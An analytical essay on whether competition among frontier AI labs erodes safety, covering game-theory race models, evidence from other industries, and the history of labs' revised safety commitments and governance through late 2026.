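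The leading closed labs are much closer to each other. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same score, 53, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes the three companies as taking turns in the lead during September and October, even as they called for the industry to slow down. Equal scores don't translate directly into days of lead time, but when the lead changes within weeks, a two-week delay can decide which lab holds it.

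The American labs can slow down more together than any of them can alone. By Amodei's reasoning about America's lead over China, they could jointly give up about three months of that lead if Moonshot's Kimi is the strongest Chinese model. A single lab that slowed down by three months would fall behind its American competitors long before Moonshot caught up.

These measurements cover only public models. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A lab deciding whether to pause has to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models are, and it may overestimate them.

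### When each lab would hold back if the others did

A lab's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treated this decision as a game between two companies. Each can either hold back, which means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or race. The letters stand for Lab A's payoffs.

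| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | *a* | *b* |
| Lab A races | *c* | *d* |

If Lab A thinks that Lab B will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back too when

*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d*

Suppose a lab's payoff is *a* = 3 if both labs hold back, *b* = 0 if only it holds back, *c* = 4 if only it races, and *d* = 1 if both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma because *c > a > d > b*. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, even if it trusts the other to hold back, although both would be better off if both held back.

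Suppose instead that a lab that races against a careful rival earns only 2, perhaps because customers or courts punish it for an accident. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each lab does best by matching its rival's choice to hold back or race. With these payoffs, Lab A should hold back if it thinks Lab B is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which match the terms of the inequality:

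- **High trust:** each lab is confident that the other will hold back (*p* is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both hold back (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** a lab loses little if it holds back alone (*b* is not much worse than the alternatives).
- **Low advantage:** a lab gains little by racing while the other holds back (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both race (*d* is low).

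Small changes in the payoffs can greatly alter how much a lab must trust its rival to hold back before it does the same. In the assurance game, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 50% to 33%. Raising the payoff for racing against a careful rival from 2 to 2.8 instead increases the threshold from 50% to 83%. According to Askell and colleagues, close competition increases what a lab can gain by racing while its rival holds back, and therefore makes each lab less confident that the other will hold back.

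Repeated interaction can help labs sustain restraint, because a lab that abandons it today can expect its rivals to retaliate in the next round. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble an assurance game, in which each lab prefers restraint as long as the others also show it. The threat of retaliation works less well if progress is so fast that the labs expect few further rounds. It also requires labs to see what their rivals are doing. They cannot always tell whether a rival has abandoned restraint, because safety investment is a matter of degree and a company may spend too little without intending to.

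The joint statements of September 2026 do not show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, because it too prefers everyone holding back to everyone racing. The difference would appear only after rivals had verifiably slowed, when a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to speed up and one in an assurance game would keep its word. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow its research only if the industry does. That fits an assurance game, as does Anthropic's own argument that restraint is a collective action problem, but a lab with no intention of slowing down could say the same things.

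An agreement to slow down can help by raising trust or by changing the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, whether the two sides can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are.

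### When a safety advance leads to more risk

Better safety techniques make restraint easier, but they can also change what a competitor is willing to deploy. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They found that making the most dangerous version safer can help less than expected, or even do harm, if neither side had been using it.

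Suppose two rivals can each choose between a powerful system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one with a 5% chance. Both judge 30% too high and use the weaker system. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 15%, and both rivals decide that its advantages are now worth the risk. Each rival is taking a 15% risk instead of a 5% one. If the researchers had brought the powerful system's risk below 5%, switching to it would have made everyone safer.

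Risk compensation occurs when a safety improvement leads rivals to use a more powerful and dangerous version of a technology. It does not occur if they were already using the most powerful version, because any safety improvement then reduces the risk they are taking. Frontier safety frameworks partly build in risk compensation by allowing a lab to train or release more capable models once it has better safeguards. The lab ends up taking more risk if the danger grows faster than its safeguards improve.

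Stafford and colleagues also found that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard cuts corners on safety only if it catches up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has little other chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This complicates the argument that competition becomes dangerous as rivals draw level. A lab that has fallen behind and urgently needs growth may be more willing to drop a safeguard than one that is level with its competitors.

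Their model is about governments, which may be more hostile to each other than companies are. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as artificial general intelligence approaches. Two American firms may see each other's success as a commercial setback and a Chinese firm's success as something much worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a lab can be in a low-enmity race and a high-enmity race at the same time.

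### Weak points in the race models

Most of these results depend on a large reward for being first, and that reward may not exist. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulation. Some of the business research they cite concludes that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

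Copying may matter a great deal in AI. American labs accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot attributes the progress of its earlier model, Kimi K3, to its own design work. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because it improved after American labs had strengthened their defences against copying. If followers depend partly on the leader's models, a leader that pauses will also slow them down and lose less of its lead than the race models predict.

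Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single finishing line. So far the labs have been in something closer to a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead and a new contest begins with every generation of models. Losing one round matters less if the next is a few months away. Askell and colleagues note that labs still have an incentive to speed up, especially when the gap is small, but that a leader far enough ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. However, progress could become extremely fast if labs use their best models to develop the next ones. Gaps between companies would then probably widen over time, and a few weeks' delay could grow into a lasting disadvantage. In that case, the assumption of a single finishing line would become more realistic.

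The formula *c − s* treats every precaution as a handicap, but some safety work also improves the product, as InstructGPT's training did. Armstrong and colleagues' model applies only to precautions that leave a lab at a net disadvantage.

Companies also care about things other than winning. Askell and colleagues assume companies are driven purely by profit in order to examine a bad case, but say they do not find this plausible. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A lab that expects its rivals to think only of profit has less reason to trust them, and so less reason to hold back.

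### Emissions tests, credit ratings and airlines

Evidence from other industries can show whether competition lowers standards in practice. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can illegally pass cars that should fail in order to keep customers who may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

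Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points after the team controlled for area and each car's type, age and mileage. This effect is larger than it sounds because only 7% of cars failed. Using a slightly lower estimate, the team calculated that an extra competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

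Several checks suggest that competition caused the leniency. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when others were nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages responded to each extra competitor about four times as strongly as established ones, and most new garages closed within two years. If AI follows the same pattern, the labs most likely to weaken their standards are new ones struggling to survive.

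Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the credit rating market, which Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated. Bond issuers pay for their ratings and want high ones. A third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007, with faster growth in some industries than others. Where its share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer investments. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

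Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which counts against the possibility that Fitch simply grew where defaults were hard to predict. One explanation they offer is that an agency has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy as long as that reputation brings future profits, and new competition reduces those profits. Defaults are rare and may come years after a rating, so an agency can be lenient for a long time before anyone notices.

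Other work on ratings makes the result less certain. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* The American evidence as a whole remains ambiguous. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another competitor, DBRS, did. It also finds signs that regulatory pressure weakens the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

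Competition did not have the same effect on American airlines. Deregulation in 1978 let them set their own fares and made it easier for new airlines to enter the market, and critics feared that airlines would cut spending on safety. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety afterwards and weak evidence that accident rates had improved relative to the earlier trend. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, also found no harmful effect on fatalities at major airlines between 1964 and 1986.

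One reason may be that the government deregulated prices and entry but, as another Cato Institute article stresses, kept federal safety standards and the aviation regulator's mandate in force. An airline could not win passengers by skipping inspections that the law still required. Its passengers also wanted safe flights, whereas drivers wanted their cars to pass and bond issuers wanted high ratings. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain by being early, because regulation, liability and customers' reactions make them bear more of the cost of a failure.

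Frontier labs have less of this protection, because much of their risk management is still voluntary. Customers demand some safety measures more than others. They may notice when a model invents facts and switch to a better one, but they have little way of knowing whether a lab skipped four weeks of safety training.

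## Promises to hold back, and how they have been rewritten

In April 2018, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

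OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it, if the rival had the right values and was careful enough. The argument from competition is that a lab will instead cut corners as a rival draws close. The Charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival meets the conditions for help. A rival cannot demand it, and OpenAI does not have to say whether it thinks anyone qualifies. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, although their models are about level with its own. It could defend this by saying that neither is within two years of AGI, or that neither is careful enough. Outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong, so the promise puts little pressure on OpenAI.

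### When a promise outweighs the cost of keeping it

A promise weakens the argument from competition only if the lab would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. In the earlier example, waiting four weeks left a lab with a two-week lead $300 million worse off. A promise to wait would change that lab's decision if breaking it would lose the lab more than $300 million in customers, staff and trust. If outsiders had only an even chance of noticing, the loss when they did notice would have to be more than $600 million.

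A lab can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it. The change is public, but the lab chooses when to make it and explains why, so it may lose less than it would by breaking the promise. The protection a promise offers therefore depends on its form.

| Kind of promise | Typical wording | Who can waive it | Who checks it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "We will keep this safeguard." | The lab's leaders, by changing the policy | Outsiders, if they can see the safeguard | The most, because the lab has no excuse |
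| Triggered by a capability | "We will pause if a model can do this." | The same leaders, or whoever decides what the model can do | Mainly the lab's own testers | Less, if the test results are unclear |
| Dependent on rivals | "We will do this if our competitors do." | The same leaders, or whoever judges the competitors | Almost nobody, because it takes private information from several labs | Little, because the lab can say that the condition did not hold |
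| Public goal | "We aim to do this by January." | The lab, at any time | The lab, which reports its own progress | Some embarrassment |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise triggered by a capability. It would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level matched a set of safeguards to what a model could do. ASL-3, for example, is mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It calls for filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and for better protection against theft of the weights. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the promise to pause as a public commitment that covered training as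 well as release.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its growth in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception much further, so that a promise that appeared to depend only on capabilities also depended on what rivals did. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to act.

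Anthropic has revised the policy eight times.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced the safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six; widened the exception for careless rivals; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below; split the AI research threshold in two |
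| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; separated its own plans from recommendations to the industry; introduced risk reports and a roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that it may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its mission, request outside reviews |
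| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; limited who on the staff must see complete risk reports |

When Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still the current one.

Some of these changes came from experience. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four kinds of shortfall. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The lapses were minor, and the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to publish them.

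Other changes came just as a requirement was about to take effect. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It argued that the main danger at that level was many people getting round the filters, which has little to do with theft by a few employees. The old policy also set a threshold for AI research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

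The timing looks bad, but it has an innocent explanation too, because a company learns most about a requirement by trying to meet it. Before it removed the rule, Anthropic also did much of the work the rule was meant to bring about. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although by its own reading the policy did not yet require one.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also assessed what the policy had achieved. It said that the ASL-3 standard had pushed its staff to build better filters and that the full set of safeguards had proved affordable. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed Anthropic's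 example.

This is the "race to the top" that Amodei has long hoped for, in which competition strengthens safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the spread of frameworks does show that rivals will copy a promise. It is weaker evidence that they will keep one when doing so is expensive.

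Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic had expected it to be clear when a model crossed a line. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.
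- **An anti-regulatory climate.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that no lab can build alone.** The research organisation RAND has described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. It considers the standard impossible to reach at present, and likely to require help from national security agencies.

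In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* itself, Anthropic relied on a more general argument about collective action. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so one lab can address only part of it through its own models. If a careful lab paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

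The first of the three reasons, ambiguity, makes it hard to persuade governments and rivals that a danger is real, but it did not stop Anthropic from acting alone. The company had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases anyway. The political climate explains why a pause might have to last a long time. The third reason comes closest to explaining why Anthropic gave up the promise, but the old policy already required the company to pause if it could not build the safeguards it needed. Anthropic had since come to think that this might really happen, and that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

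That is the argument from competition in a lab's own words, but Anthropic adds that it would be giving up a promise for the sake of safety, because the world is better off with a careful lab at the frontier. The claim may be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which judges for itself whether it is careful enough. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would still stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders would find this promise even harder to check than a capability threshold, because it depends on a belief inside the company.

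### What critics and supporters replied

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company took a danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, and then going ahead anyway, would not have the same effect.

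Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If its safeguards had fallen behind, it could have paused and lost ground, used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped the promise and said why. Using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company were honest about its limits than keep a commitment it would not follow. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

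This defence of the rewrite supports much of the pessimists' case. If the best argument for withdrawing a promise is that the lab would not have kept it, then the promise was never going to hold under commercial and competitive pressure.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to think the policy was more binding than that. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had done nothing to correct that impression. Others say the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

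Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic needed to retreat so far. Williams and Freund suggest promises it could have made regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. Finally, they worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports that came with it.

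### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by leading states could not steal and misuse such a model, which would probably require security close to RAND's SL4 standard. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish what it finds, but it does not promise to reach SL4.

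Some of the remaining promises are unconditional. Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

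Anthropic's safety roadmap, by contrast, lists public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that finds ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can therefore lead to safety work, but this one involved research that Anthropic had a reason to do anyway, and it did not require the company to delay a model.

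Anthropic can change any of these commitments if the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a revision and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

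### Appendix A, applied to an invented lab

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the promises that depend on rivals in Appendix A. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, measured by a mix of computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times more powerful (9 × 9) in a year.

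| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
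| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose a lab, Northgate, adopts these rules. It is about to finish a highly capable model, and its only serious rival, the careless Eastway, is 12 months behind. Northgate needs 10 months of security work before it can argue that the risk is contained. The first scenario applies, so Northgate has to wait. Six months later, Eastway has sped up and is only two months from an equivalent model. Northgate may now decide that its lead is no longer significant. If it does, its duty to delay ends with four months of security work still to do.

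Now suppose the two labs are level from the start. Northgate is not in the lead, and Eastway cannot make a strong argument for safety, so neither of the scenarios that require a delay applies. If Eastway has one very good safeguard, Northgate must try to match it, but can release its model in the meantime, as long as it publishes its risk report and maintains its basic protections. Adding a third, very careful lab would not change this, because the second scenario requires strong safety measures from every relevant competitor, and Eastway would still fall short.

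Appendix A therefore requires a delay when a lab has time to spare or when its rivals are careful. This is a sensible rule for an assurance game, since under it a lab holds back if it is confident that the others will. But it requires no delay when a careless rival is close, which is the situation the argument from competition is about.

The standard of proof also makes delay less likely. The first two scenarios require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, but labs know little about each other's unreleased models. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from a high level of safeguards and allowed Anthropic to go lower if rivals were careless, whereas the new one starts lower and calls for more only if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

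### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its rules' threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

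METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but had found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

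Reaching the threshold probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Rival labs' models were so close to its own that it could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and there is little sign that it could vouch for the safety of every competitor. Even so, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month. A lab can therefore hold back when no promise requires it, though it can also withdraw a promise it has made.

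### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, also lets a rival's behaviour affect its safeguards, but it starts from the opposite end. The framework tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. If another developer releases or develops a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements on these conditions:

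1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Under this clause, Northgate would begin with full safeguards even if it were level with Eastway. It could not lower them in secret, or because of a rumour or a forecast. These are advantages over Appendix A. The clause's weakness is that it would let Northgate lower its safeguards almost to Eastway's level. Suppose Northgate's safeguards score 9 out of 10 and Eastway's score 3. The last condition would allow Northgate to drop to 4, and if Eastway then fell to 1, Northgate could drop to 2.

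The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it is weakest when it is most needed, after one lab has released an unguarded model. By then criminals can get what they want from Eastway's model, so Northgate can truthfully say that a second unguarded model adds little danger, and every other lab can make the same argument. OpenAI also makes these judgements itself, and its leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that advises them. The framework does sometimes lead to restraint, as in August 2026, when OpenAI cited it in slowing the release of Astra.

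Google DeepMind's competitor clause is shorter and vaguer than OpenAI's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company said it would pause development or release, or take other measures, if a model was about to reach a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI, it did not commit to announcing when it reduced its safeguards or to keeping them stronger than those of the least careful lab.

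Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, had a similar effect because of how it defined critical risk. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would not meet that definition, and the promise to stop would lapse without Meta having to invoke an exception. Meta has since published a more detailed framework that also covers loss of control over AI.

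Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their safeguards depend on what rivals did by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its RSP, so the retreat appears to have started before that version. If any single change started it, Anthropic's own wider exception of October 2024 is a more likely candidate. The labs may have copied each other's exceptions as readily as they had copied the original policy, or they may all have faced the same pressure.

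### How far companies have kept their word

The most systematic measurement of compliance covers an easier set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting models' capabilities and limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments to grade what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

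A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the team could credit only what it could find. A lab may have good security without disclosing it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The study is also only indirect evidence about competition. Most of the commitments are much easier to keep than a promise to pause a training run, and the 16 companies include several that do not build frontier models. Still, if companies often fail to show that they have kept easy promises, it would be optimistic to expect them to do better with harder ones.

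The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, dealt directly with promises to pause. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's individual grades confidential.

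The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The panel wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It also noted that earlier in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive said they supported slowing down only if others stopped too, and none offered to go first.

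| Company | Overall grade | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

The panel rated Anthropic's framework the best, even though the company had just withdrawn the best-known promise in the field. The grade covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, so detailed reports can make up for a missing commitment. The panel still urged Anthropic to restore the promise. It also recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without executives' agreement.

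Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the index penalises developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new documents, and Anthropic acknowledges its own change.

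Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise supports the argument from competition under the four tests, but less strongly than an abandoned pause would. A pause would have been costly, rivals had made no firmer promise, and Anthropic was free to change its policy. However, it gave up the promise before having to act on it, and it did not remove any existing safeguard. Labs have been much quicker to weaken promises about the future than to remove safeguards they already have.

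All of these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, but that may change soon. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

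## Who can hold a lab to a costly choice

In the earlier example, a lab with a two-week lead gained $300 million by skipping four weeks of safety training. A promise that the lab can rewrite does little to reduce that gain. Others might keep the lab from skipping the training, either by making it lose more than $300 million if it does or by taking the decision away from whoever would profit. Those who might do this are the lab's board and owners, its employees, the recruits and customers it competes for, governments, and rivals who agree to hold back too.

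### Boards and owners

A board can protect a safety-motivated choice, even an unprofitable one, by dismissing a chief executive who wants to drop it. OpenAI's directors had unusual freedom to do this in 2023 because a nonprofit controlled the business, investors' returns were capped, and the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to shareholders. On 17 November 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned five days after the dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted for it left the board.

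The episode is better evidence about power than about safety. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for a replacement. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. A board that ordered a long pause could face the same revolt.

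In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Before the change, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed it, obtained conditions. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release.

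OpenAI cannot drop these conditions by itself, so they are more binding than anything in its Preparedness Framework. It could still ask to loosen them, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that such a request would not be surprising if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. The committee's best-known power is over releases, so its authority over a training run is less clear.

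Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a defence if shareholders complain that a pause cost them money. This status does not let the public sue the directors for failing to pause, because under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance profit and public benefit.

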